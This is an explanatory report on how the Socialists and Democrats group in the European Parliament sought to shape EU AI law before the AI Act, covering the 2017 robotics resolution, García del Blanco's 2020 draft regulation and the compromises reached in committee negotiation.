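# The Socialists and Democrats' Work on AI Law Before the EU AI Act Proposal

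## How could the European Parliament influence AI law before a law was proposed?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially a product safety law that sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks and bans a few uses.

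On 20 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Parliament asked it for a regulation on the ethics of AI and attached a complete draft. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in Parliament, wrote the report behind that request. His group also took part in the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which began work in September 2020. Parts of García del Blanco's draft resemble parts of the Commission's proposal, but we can't tell from this who influenced whom, because the Commission had published its own plans for regulating AI in February 2020, eight months before Parliament voted.

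### Who proposes and who decides

Most EU laws pass through three institutions. The Commission writes a proposal. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend it and must agree on a single text before it becomes law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (2020), a paper from the public administration institute EIPA, explains that an independent body should make sure negotiations take account of the general interest and should offset the differences in size between member states.

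Unlike members of many national parliaments, a member of the European Parliament cannot introduce a bill. By the time Parliament formally receives a text, the Commission has chosen the definitions, the scope and the type of law, and amendments start from those choices. Anyone in Parliament who wants to influence them has to act earlier.

Members sit in political groups rather than national delegations. In 2020 the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was the largest group, and the S&D was second, with about a fifth of the 705 seats. The liberal group, Renew Europe, known until 2019 as ALDE, was third. No group had a majority, so each needed votes from other groups to pass anything.

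For each report, a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft the text and negotiate it. The other political groups may each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them, usually over compromise amendments that several groups can support. The committee votes on the resulting text, and then the full Parliament votes. Other committees can add opinions, for which they appoint their own rapporteurs and shadows. For example, when a liberal member wrote the Internal Market Committee's opinion on robotics in 2016, the S&D's shadow was Virginie Rozière, according to Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary files. Writing the first draft gives the rapporteur an advantage, but a majority of Parliament decides the final text.

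### Article 225 and the 2019 pledge

Parliament can publish its opinion on any subject in an own-initiative report, which the Commission is free to ignore. It can also use a stronger tool, the legislative own-initiative report, to ask the Commission to submit a proposal on any matter that Parliament thinks needs an EU law. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must give its reasons if it declines such a request.

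The request needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. In a Parliament of 705 members, the threshold was 353. Ridley (2021), in *The European Parliament as legislator*, gives this requirement as one reason why requests are rare. Another is that members worry that overusing requests would make them less effective.

The treaty sets no deadline for the Commission to respond to a request from Parliament, but the *Framework Agreement on relations between the European Parliament and the European Commission* (2010) does. Within three months of Parliament's vote, the Commission must report on what it will do, so its reply to a request adopted on 20 October 2020 was due by 20 January 2021. It must then present a proposal within a year or include one in its work programme for the following year. If it does neither, it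 must give Parliament a detailed explanation. The agreement does not oblige the Commission to use Parliament's wording or accept its main ideas.

In practice, the Commission often did little. Ridley judges its replies poor in both timing and substance. In 2022, members complained that the Commission had not followed up on most of the legislative initiative reports adopted since 2011, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament's right of initiative*.

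Ursula von der Leyen offered to change this when she sought Parliament's support as candidate for Commission President. In *A Union that strives for more*, von der Leyen (2019) made this promise for cases where a majority of members requested a law: "I commit to responding with a legislative act". She also told Parliament that her commissioners would work with it while it designed and debated the resolutions making such requests. Any act would have to respect proportionality (the EU does no more than the aim requires), subsidiarity (it acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) and the principles of better law-making, such as assessing a law's likely effects beforehand.

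This promise was political and did not change the treaty. Promising "a legislative act" also did not commit the Commission to proposing the act that Parliament had drafted. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) maintained that it had kept its word by answering Article 225 resolutions with legislative proposals, subject to the same principles. The European Parliament (2026) nonetheless went on to negotiate firmer follow-up and approved a new framework agreement that March. The 2010 rules were in force when García del Blanco made his request.

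In the same programme, von der Leyen also promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. She made this promise before García del Blanco's report existed, so a proposal that came after his request was not necessarily a response to it.

### The first attempt: robots in 2017

The S&D had already led one Article 225 request in this field. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee handles civil law, intellectual property and ethical questions about new technologies. In January 2015 it set up a working group on robotics and AI, according to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Mady Delvaux, an S&D member from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, and Parliament adopted her report on 16 February 2017. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to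 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Either figure exceeds the 376 votes that an Article 225 request needed in the 751-seat Parliament of the time.

The main subject was liability: who pays when a robot causes damage? In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members reasoned that existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. A machine that learns from its own experience may behave in ways that none of them could foresee. Members therefore requested a directive, a type of EU law that sets aims and leaves each member state to write the rules that achieve them. (García del Blanco would ask for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.)

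MEPs left the choice of liability rule open and asked the Commission to weigh strict liability against a "risk management" approach. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The risk management approach focuses on the person who was able to minimise the risk. Under either approach, MEPs wanted compulsory insurance and a fund for victims whom no policy covered. They also recommended an EU-wide register of advanced robots and a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, and asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. They included a principle that applied well beyond robots, that it should always be possible to give the reasons for a decision taken with the help of AI if it can substantially affect people's lives.

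Members listed six legal solutions for the Commission to examine when it assessed the effects of a future law. Almost all the public argument concerned the last, a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons in a comparable sense, since they can own assets and a court can order them to pay.

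The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* summarised the debate before the vote. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if lawmakers shifted all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Delvaux said in the same debate that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such.

The objections grew after the vote. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. They said Parliament had only a superficial understanding of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also warned that if lawmakers modelled a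 robot's legal personality on a human's, the robot might acquire human rights, which they thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), run by legal researchers at Utrecht University.

The critics were right that electronic personality was in the resolution and would have moved responsibility towards the machine, but it was much less prominent there than the dispute implied. Parliament only asked the Commission to study the idea, and left it out of the annexed recommendations for the directive. Members also wrote in the resolution that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In Robohub's opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), the writer regretted that headlines about personhood had drawn attention away from the rest of the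 report, above all the code of conduct.

Delvaux had also suffered setbacks inside Parliament. She had argued for a debate on a universal basic income in case robots made work scarce. After the vote, she complained that a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, the EPP and conservatives had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. The final resolution also left out a proposal in the committee's report to let consumers collectively claim compensation from the makers of faulty machines.

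The Commission replied in May 2017. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, it would evaluate whether the existing directive on defective products could cover advanced robots, consider risk-based liability rules and review the safety rules for machinery. It saw no need for an agency and offered a high-level advisory body instead. The summary mentions no commitment to the directive that Parliament had requested and no position on electronic personality. Article 225 allowed the Commission to reply without committing to a directive. Parliament had made only general recommendations, which the Commission would have had to turn into law itself, and in 2017 no Commission President had promised to answer such requests with legislation.

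### From voluntary guidelines to the White Paper

The Commission's work on AI began with ethics rather than law. In 2018 it adopted an AI strategy and appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write guidelines. Smuha notes that the Commission had no new regulation in mind at that point. The EU's data protection law had only just begun to apply.

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The voluntary guidelines set out seven requirements for companies: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Much of this vocabulary was already in use before García del Blanco started writing, so its appearance in both his text and the Commission's is weak evidence of a link between them.

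According to Smuha, the Commission then changed course because the expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations were demanding binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. On 19 February 2020, within von der Leyen's first 100 days, the Commission published its White Paper on AI. It was a consultation document, not the legislation she had promised, but it showed what a future law might look like.

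The White Paper's central idea was to reserve new binding duties for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed that an application should normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. A program that schedules hospital appointments meets the first condition but would normally fail the second, because a fault in it rarely endangers anyone. A risky use in a sector outside the list would also be exempt from the new duties, with some exceptions. The Commission would treat AI in recruitment, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from bodily features such as the face), as high-risk in any sector.

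### García del Blanco and the reports of 2020

The Legal Affairs Committee made García del Blanco its rapporteur on the ethics of AI, and seven other committees contributed opinions. In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the committee said the expert group's principles were a good starting point but could not ensure that developers and users act fairly. It held that ethical principles work only when they are also law and someone is responsible for checking compliance. The committee described the law it was requesting as a follow-up to the Commission's White Paper.

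Two more reports went through the committee at the same time. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, covered civil liability, the central question in Delvaux's resolution. Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of Renew Europe, covered intellectual property. The European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative* calls García del Blanco's and Voss's reports "legislative initiatives" because they formally requested laws under Article 225. It calls Séjourné's, which made no such request, a report. Séjourné's text included a line against giving AI legal personality, which Parliament had asked the Commission to consider three years earlier.

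Another S&D member, Tudor Ciuhodaru of Romania, was rapporteur for the draft report on AI in policing and criminal justice. He wanted a moratorium on facial recognition for law enforcement, according to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*. Unlike this draft and Delvaux's report, García del Blanco's draft included the text of a regulation, so the Commission would have a specific law to accept, adapt or reject.

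The Commission had by then decided to legislate. On 14 October 2020, six days before the vote, Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders confirmed that a law could come as early as 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. He mentioned the White Paper's idea that an AI product might have to pass a test or come with documentation before it went on sale. Parliament could no longer affect whether the Commission would propose an AI law, but the law's contents were still undecided.

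## What law did Ibán García del Blanco's report ask for?

Parliament adopted García del Blanco's report by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The report's attached draft law had 24 articles and a list of high-risk sectors and uses. A few general rules would apply to all AI, but the detailed duties would apply only to high-risk AI. An independent public authority in each member state would decide which systems were high-risk, check them and certify those that passed.

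The committee's version of the draft often refers to the wrong article. The European Parliament corrected most of these errors in the text it adopted, which is titled *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020) in Romanian.

### Which technologies and which people?

Under Article 3, the regulation would apply whenever someone developed, deployed or used any part of the technology in the EU, even if the software, algorithms or data were outside the EU or, as with cloud computing, had no single location. A foreign company with European customers would therefore have to comply, and so would a European company that developed a system in the EU only for export.

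Article 4 defines AI as a system, either software or part of a device, that shows intelligent behaviour, for example by gathering and interpreting information about its surroundings and acting with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. Parliament adapted this definition from a Commission communication of April 2018. The regulation would also cover robotics and "related technologies", a term that includes anything capable of detecting "biometric, genetic or other data". Read literally, that could include a digital thermometer, but most of the duties concern only high-risk systems, so the term's breadth matters less than it seems to.

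The draft defines a developer as whoever makes the decisions that control how a system is developed. A deployer has a controlling or managing role in the system's deployment, makes decisions about it, controls the risk, and benefits from the deployment. Anyone who uses the system for purposes other than development or deployment is a user. Deployment covers both selling a system and running it, so a software company and its customer could both be deployers. The preamble makes each of them responsible to the extent of their involvement, but the articles don't set out how to divide that responsibility.

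### Rules for all AI

Article 5 applies to every AI system, even harmless ones. Companies and public bodies would have to develop, deploy and use AI in line with EU law and with full respect for human dignity, autonomy, safety and the other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would also have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's rules on privacy in electronic communications when processing personal data. Much of this was already law. The main change would be for private companies, because the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

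Article 17 also applies to AI that isn't high-risk. National authorities would set governance standards for all systems, and developers and deployers would have to check the quality of outside data sources where feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, where MEPs wrote that the regulation's obligations should apply only to high-risk technologies.

### Duties for high-risk AI

Articles 6 to 12 contain the main duties. Article 7 requires full human oversight of a high-risk system at all times. People must be able to regain full control when they need to, including by altering or halting the system. The preamble adds that technical complexity should never prevent a deployer or user from triggering a safe shutdown.

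Article 8 covers the safety and transparency of high-risk systems. A system would need protection against cyberattacks, a fallback plan, and reliable, accurate and reproducible performance. If occasional errors were unavoidable, it would have to indicate how likely they were. It would also have to let users know that they were interacting with AI and disclose its capabilities and limits. If it failed these requirements, it would have to be possible to disable the affected functions and return it to an earlier, safe state. The developer, deployer or user would have to document the system and be able to prove that it complied. Where a risk assessment called for it, and only if strictly necessary, authorities could also see the source code and the data.

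MEPs also wanted high-risk AI to be "easily explainable", so that someone could review how it worked. In the same committee report, the European Parliament conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result. The preamble softens the requirement by making the amount of explanation needed depend on the system's context and on how serious an error would be. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties or exceptions, so a company with a hard-to-explain model could not be sure of meeting Article 8.

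Article 9 requires high-risk AI to be unbiased and prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including race, gender, disability, age, religion, economic status, education and criminal record. Different treatment is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim, it is proportionate, and no alternative would interfere less with equal treatment. The text makes no such exception for bias and sets no threshold for how much is too much. Parliament defined bias as a prejudiced "personal or social perception" of people based on their traits. That describes a human attitude, which an auditor can't measure directly in software. The preamble comes closer to a workable test because it mentions worse results for a person or group.

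Article 10, on social responsibility and gender equality, is even harder to apply. Some of its requirements are fairly clear, such as respecting workers' rights and not interfering in elections, but a high-risk system would also have to promote good education and digital literacy. A hospital or a traffic control centre would struggle to show that its software did this, and the draft gives authorities no method for judging it.

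Under Article 11, the national authority would assess each high-risk system's environmental effects, including its energy use, waste and carbon footprint, and ensure measures were in place to reduce them.

Article 12 covers remote biometric identification in public areas. Only public authorities could use it, and only for purposes of substantial public interest. According to the preamble, these include protecting people and dealing with national emergencies but not protecting property. The authorities would have to disclose the use to the public, keep it proportionate, and limit it to specific aims, places and periods.

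Article 13 of the draft gives people a right to seek redress if a high-risk AI system harmed them in breach of EU law and the regulation's duties. It doesn't specify a procedure, a deadline or a form of compensation.

### How would an authority decide what was high-risk?

Under Article 14, the national authority would consider the sector, the specific use and the severity of the possible harm. Severity would depend on the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total damage and the effect on society. The authority would also have to apply the annex, an "exhaustive and cumulative" list of sectors and uses. A system could count as high-risk only if it matched both a listed sector and a listed use, much like the two-part test in the White Paper. The authority would also have to find a significant risk of harm that breached fundamental rights or safety rules.

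The annex lists eight sectors: employment; education; healthcare; transport; energy; defence and security; finance, banking and insurance; and the public sector, meaning asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security. It also lists 14 uses but doesn't pair them with sectors. The table matches each use with the sector that fits it best.

| Listed high-risk use | Closest listed sector |
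|---|---|
| Recruitment | Employment |
| Grading and assessing students | Education |
| Medical treatments and procedures | Healthcare |
| Automated driving | Transport |
| Traffic management | Transport |
| Energy production and distribution | Energy |
| Autonomous military systems | Defence and security |
| Granting loans | Finance, banking, insurance |
| Trading, brokering, taxation, etc. | Finance, banking, insurance |
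| Allocating public funds | Public sector |
| Public sector decisions with a significant, direct effect on rights and obligations | Public sector |
| Emissions control | Energy or transport, in some cases |
| Waste management | None obvious |
| Electoral processes and political campaigns | None obvious |

Recruitment software easily meets this test, but software that a political party uses to target voters does not. Campaigning is a listed use, but a party belongs to no obvious listed sector. An authority might try to rely on the general definition of high risk in Article 14, but it would then have to justify going beyond a list described as "exhaustive".

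Employment is a listed sector, but recruitment is the only listed use that clearly belongs to it. Software that monitors employees or recommends whom to dismiss would probably fall outside the list, even though the committee had noted that employers can use AI to monitor and evaluate workers, with consequences for their careers. The list is also supposed to be exhaustive, but it includes an "etc." after taxation.

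The Commission could fill such gaps by updating the annex through delegated acts. These acts change details of a law and take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, in this case within three months. The Commission would also keep a common list of technologies that authorities had identified as high-risk.

### Who would check compliance?

Once an authority had classed a system as high-risk, it would assess under Article 15 whether the system complied with Articles 6 to 12, and would continue to monitor it afterwards. The Commission, or another EU body, would issue binding guidelines on the method. Companies could submit their own assessment when the authority decided whether a system was high-risk, but they could not certify themselves.

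If the system passed, the authority would issue a European certificate of ethical compliance under Article 16. Companies with AI that was not high-risk could apply for the certificate voluntarily. Outside the draft law's articles, MEPs suggested in the report that public bodies could require the certificate when they bought high-risk AI, and that schools and universities should aim to use certified systems. These suggestions would have given the certificate commercial value.

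Each authority would also take complaints, advise small companies and talk regularly with researchers, industry and civil society. Under Article 19, EU whistleblower protections would cover people who reported breaches.

The Commission "and/or" other EU bodies would coordinate the national authorities, keep their risk assessments consistent, and act as a centre of expertise. They would also host a working group on security and defence. García del Blanco's explanatory statement still mentions a European agency to supervise the regulation, but the articles don't create one.

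### A CV-sorting tool made outside the EU

Suppose a company outside the EU sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer in the EU buys it. The regulation applies because the employer uses the software in the EU, even if all the data are stored on foreign servers. The software company is a developer and probably also a deployer, because deployment includes putting a system on the market. The employer is probably another deployer, since it runs the software, decides how to apply it and benefits from the results.

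The national authority then assesses the risk. Employment is a listed sector and recruitment is a listed use. Parliament's definition of harm includes the loss of an employment opportunity, and a popular tool might affect thousands of applicants, so the authority would have good grounds to class it as high-risk. If the company sold the same tool in several member states, the articles would not establish which authority should act first, and they do not require the others to accept its decision.

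The company and the employer now have to meet the duties in Articles 6 to 12. Recruiters must be able to overrule the ranking or stop using the tool. The company has to document how the software works, disclose its limits and state how often it may be wrong. If the software learnt from the past decisions of a firm that mostly hired men, it may rank women lower, which would breach Article 9.

Article 9 prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including education, but ranking people by education is a large part of what CV software does. The employer would have to rely on the exception for legitimate aims, which according to the preamble include "objective requirements for holding a professional occupation". A hospital could easily defend requiring a surgeon to have a medical degree, but a bank that set the software to favour graduates of a few universities would find it harder to show that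 it had no fairer alternative.

The authority also examines the tool's environmental effects. Article 12 doesn't apply, because the tool reads documents and doesn't identify people in public places. If the tool meets all the duties that apply, the authority issues the certificate and keeps monitoring the tool.

An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can go to the authority, which must then carry out a compliance assessment. The applicant can also seek redress under Article 13. But the applicant may not know that software ranked their CV. Article 8 requires the system to inform users, and an applicant isn't a user under Article 4. Elsewhere in the report, MEPs wrote that employers should tell applicants in writing when they use AI in recruitment and explain how to request a human review. Putting this in an article would have helped the applicant more than several of the broader principles.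 Without it, the applicant would have had to rely on the GDPR's existing rules on automated decisions.

### What was missing?

The requested regulation has no list of banned practices. It would treat even autonomous military systems as a high-risk use. In the accompanying resolution, however, the committee repeated Parliament's call for an international ban on lethal weapons that strike without meaningful human control.

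The proposed regulation has no article on fines either. Member states would have to take all necessary measures to enforce it, which would allow them to set their own penalties. But if those penalties differed between countries, companies would face the uneven enforcement that a common EU law was supposed to prevent. The assessment of high-risk systems is compulsory, but the consequences of failing or avoiding it are unclear, because the articles don't prohibit selling a system before its assessment or expressly allow authorities to withdraw it from the market.

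Parliament asked for restrictions on facial recognition, not a ban. Police forces and other public authorities could use it in public places under the conditions in Article 12, which do not include a court's permission for each use. Private companies apparently could not use it there at all. However, Article 12 is in the chapter that applies only to high-risk AI, and the annex doesn't list remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. A shop that scanned customers' faces could argue that the restriction didn't apply because retail isn't a listed sector and its system was therefore not high-risk. MEPs probably didn't intend this, since they wrote in Article 12 that the technology carries specific risks for fundamental rights.

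### Why binding rules?

García del Blanco began his explanatory statement with the 1982 film *Blade Runner*, in which the hunter Deckard remarks that machines are either a benefit or a hazard, and that the beneficial ones are not his problem. He argued that public authorities, unlike Deckard, had to pursue the benefits of AI as well as guard against its dangers. He answered supporters of self-regulation that public institutions have aims beyond profit, such as preventing discrimination and building a fairer and more environmentally sustainable society.

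He also thought that the EU had to act quickly. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds*, a statement published before the final vote, he said the EU had a "window of opportunity" to set binding standards and become a world leader. He warned that without such standards, it risked failing to protect fundamental rights. Tiemo Wölken, the group's coordinator for legal affairs, argued that concentrating legal duties on high-risk technologies would protect people while supporting innovation. He called Parliament's position a "cautious but determined first step".

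García del Blanco gave good reasons for not leaving public aims to companies, but no examples of companies ignoring the Commission's voluntary guidelines, which were only 18 months old. The committee made a stronger argument when it observed that the people who use AI and the people subject to it are in unequal positions. Job applicants can't choose which software an employer uses or inspect it before they apply, so they can do little to reward companies that follow voluntary principles.

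The proposal would burden companies and national authorities most. MEPs wanted to limit the burden on small companies, and they made a careful study of the law's effects a condition for going further. They also asked member states to fund the authorities properly. The authorities would need the money because public officials would have to assess every high-risk system themselves, including software, medical devices and vehicles, which require very different expertise.

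MEPs expected common rules to spare companies from following different national laws. They also expected greater trust in AI to give the EU a "unique competitive advantage". All three of Parliament's AI resolutions that October called for a harmonised approach, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *What is the European Parliament's position on artificial intelligence* (2020).

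The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) made the case for EU action. It is an added value assessment, a study of what a common law could achieve that separate national laws could not. It draws on a technical report by Pankowska, *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*. According to a notice in the assessment, its contents are the responsibility of its authors alone and not an official position of Parliament. The final resolution cites the assessment, but the committee's report of 8 October does not, so it may have done more to support the finished draft than to shape it.

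The economic argument depended partly on legal certainty, which Parliament named as one of the law's aims. The draft gave companies some certainty about who would assess their systems, but much less about how an authority would judge whether a system was unbiased or promoted digital literacy.

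## What did the Socialists and Democrats win and give up in negotiation?

García del Blanco's group cast five of the 24 votes in the Legal Affairs Committee's final decision on his report. Even with the Greens, the Left and all four members of Renew Europe, he would have had 12 votes, one short of a majority, so he had good reason to bargain with the EPP.

He presented his draft in spring 2020. Members tabled 1,489 amendments to it and to the other committees' draft opinions, by Parltrack's count. Each amendment reproduces the passage it would change, so they show both the draft's original wording and who wanted to change it. Where the adopted text repeats an amendment's wording, the group behind that amendment probably got what it asked for, although other members sometimes proposed much the same thing.

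The S&D gave ground on three important points.

| Issue | Draft, spring 2020 | Changes sought | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI the detailed duties cover | All AI | EPP and Renew: high-risk AI only. Greens: duties that rise with risk | High-risk AI only |
| When people can regain control | "At any time" | EPP: "when needed" | "When needed" |
| EU-level supervision | A new agency | EPP: no agency. Renew: consider an existing EU body. Greens: keep the agency | The Commission, other EU bodies or both |

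### All AI or only high-risk AI?

García del Blanco's draft applied most of its duties to "any" AI. A music app and software for diagnosing cancer would both have had to help narrow the gender gap and encourage good education. Risk mattered only at the next stage, when national authorities would check systems that carried a significant risk of breaching the draft's ethical principles.

Renew and the EPP both wanted the regulation to cover only high-risk AI. Stéphane Séjourné, Renew's shadow rapporteur, proposed the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use, with an exhaustive list that the Commission could update (Parltrack, *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*). Axel Voss of the EPP added a paragraph expressly excluding all other AI (Parltrack, *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*). Andrzej Halicki, also of the EPP, backed many of the same amendments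 as Voss (Parltrack, *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)*).

The two groups disagreed about what high risk meant. Voss wanted to define high-risk AI as only AI whose autonomous operation could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random and impossible to predict in advance". This definition might have excluded a CV-sorting tool that consistently ranked women lower, because anyone who tested the tool could predict the harm. Parliament left out the randomness condition but adopted the factors Voss listed for judging the severity of harm.

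Séjourné and Voss also disagreed about how systems should be classified and who should decide. Séjourné wanted the list to determine the classification and proposed deleting the article on risk assessment. Voss wanted national authorities to assess each system, using a common list drawn up with the Commission. Parliament adopted an exhaustive annex, a risk assessment by the authorities and a common list, which helps explain why its classification rules are so awkward.

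In September, negotiators added finance and insurance to the annex's high-risk sectors and removed the environment, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies*. But they kept waste management and emissions control among the high-risk uses, so waste management had no obvious sector in the adopted annex.

Sergey Lagodinsky, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, wanted duties to increase gradually with risk. In amendments listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2012(INL)*, he also called for compulsory human rights assessments of medium-risk systems. But even he accepted that AI in the lowest risk category needed no duties beyond existing law. García del Blanco's draft was broader than the Greens' position here, and he would have struggled to defend it.

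The S&D gave up more in this concession on systems in the middle of the risk scale. Under the spring draft, the makers and users of software that monitors employees would have had to respect workers' rights and avoid discrimination, whatever the software's level of risk. Under the adopted text, they would probably have escaped these duties. Existing labour and equality law would still have applied, but the S&D had campaigned on workers' rights and had reason to want more protection than that law provided.

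Parliament kept some rules for all AI. The EPP wanted to insert "high-risk" into Article 5, on respect for fundamental rights, and Renew wanted to delete the general governance standards that became part of Article 17. Parliament accepted neither change. The contradiction between the preamble and Article 17 is probably left over from this dispute.

### Control "at any time" or "when needed"?

*Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework*, a notice from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, highlights the draft's opening paragraph, in which García del Blanco wanted people to be able to regain control of AI "at any time". The EPP proposed "when needed" instead, both there and in the article on human control. Renew wanted to limit the paragraph to high-risk AI but offered no substitute for "at any time". The Greens kept the phrase, but the EPP's wording prevailed.

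For example, if people must be able to regain control of a self-driving car at any time, the manufacturer has to let a passenger take over even when that would be dangerous. If they must be able to regain control when needed, the manufacturer could block the controls at that moment and argue that nobody needed them. The adopted article doesn't establish who decides when control is needed, so a company could try to decide that itself.

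The concession was still smaller than the two phrases suggest. The spring draft's article guaranteed control at any time only where the AI risked breaching the regulation's ethical principles. Parliament also kept the requirement for full human oversight of high-risk systems at all times. Someone would therefore always have to monitor the self-driving car, even if that person could not always take control of it.

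### Why was there no new agency?

In the draft, a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence would have supervised the regulation, issued guidance, coordinated the national authorities and developed the certificate of ethical compliance. It would also have supported regular exchanges with civil society and other interested parties.

Most groups questioned the proposed European AI agency when the Legal Affairs Committee discussed the draft on 12 May 2020. They were the EPP, Renew, the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID) and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*. García del Blanco said he was prepared to revise his text, but not because of cost. He told his colleagues that they should drop the agency only if it had "no added value".

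The EPP then proposed deleting every reference to the agency. Voss wrote that the goal was to avoid creating another agency, and that the Commission should find "an appropriate solution" for coordinating the member states. Renew suggested that the Commission consider giving the work to an existing body, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor or the European Ombudsman. The Greens supported a new agency and wanted a centre of expertise attached to it.

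In its final report, the committee asked the Commission to find "an appropriate solution to structure such coordination", wording close to Voss's. It kept the centre of expertise as a task for the Commission or other EU bodies. The Commission could still have proposed an agency, but Parliament no longer asked for one.

García del Blanco still argued for an agency in his explanatory statement. A rapporteur writes this statement personally and the committee doesn't vote on it, so it didn't have to match the compromise. But the statement had no legal force and did not commit the other groups.

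The S&D lost something useful here, because an agency responsible for coordinating the authorities' mandates could have settled which of them should act first when a company sold the same tool in several countries. The Commission could have done this too, but García del Blanco let the Commission decide how much coordination there would be.

### What did the group keep?

The clearest success was Article 10, on social responsibility and gender equality. Both the EPP and Renew proposed deleting its list of social aims, which included healthy democracy, workers' rights, good education and digital literacy. García del Blanco kept these aims, but only for high-risk AI. The victory was mainly political, since authorities would have struggled to apply such broad aims.

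The EPP failed to remove the draft's protection for whistleblowers, and Renew failed to remove the authorities' assessment of environmental effects, which Parliament kept for high-risk systems. These provisions would have been easier to apply than Article 10, because the EU already had a whistleblower directive and authorities can measure energy use.

Negotiation also added two things that García del Blanco had not proposed. The right to seek redress, which became Article 13, came from Renew. Séjourné proposed that the Commission issue binding guidelines on how authorities should assess compliance. Both additions fit the S&D's aim of enforceable law, so the final text was not just a weaker version of the draft.

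The rules on facial recognition became stricter. García del Blanco had refused to propose a ban, and his draft set conditions only for public authorities that used remote recognition in a national emergency. Voss proposed limiting remote identification in public places to purposes of "substantial public interest". Lagodinsky wanted to ban mass surveillance and private companies' use of biometric technologies in public spaces. The compromise adopted Voss's condition and reserved the technology for public authorities. This gave the Greens much of what they wanted on private use but still allowed police forces to use the technology.

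### The votes

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 1 October 2020 by 20 votes to 0, with 4 abstentions. Six members of the EPP, five of the S&D, four of Renew, two Greens, two members of the ECR and one unattached member voted for it. Three members of ID abstained, as did Manon Aubry, the only member of the Left who voted.

Renew Europe's account of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), emphasised that the report introduced the notion of high-risk technologies. The spring draft already contained that notion, but Renew could fairly claim credit for making most of the duties depend on it.

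The resolution passed in plenary on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 206 more votes in favour than an Article 225 request needed. Members were voting on the compromise, and many of them might not have supported the spring draft, so the margin does not prove that García del Blanco conceded more than he had to.

According to Parltrack, members voted separately on six amendments, one of the definitions in Article 4, and Article 10 before the final vote. They split the votes on the definition and Article 10 into two parts, so members could accept one part and reject the other. The social aims that the EPP and Renew had tried to delete in committee were still in Article 10 when Parliament adopted the resolution.

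### A special committee that could not request a law

The groups were also arguing about a special committee on AI. Petitjean and Fontana reported in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* that the EPP, the S&D and Renew shared out the chairs of several new committees in early 2020. The EPP got the committee on cancer, the S&D got the one on disinformation and a subcommittee on taxation, and Renew got the one on AI.

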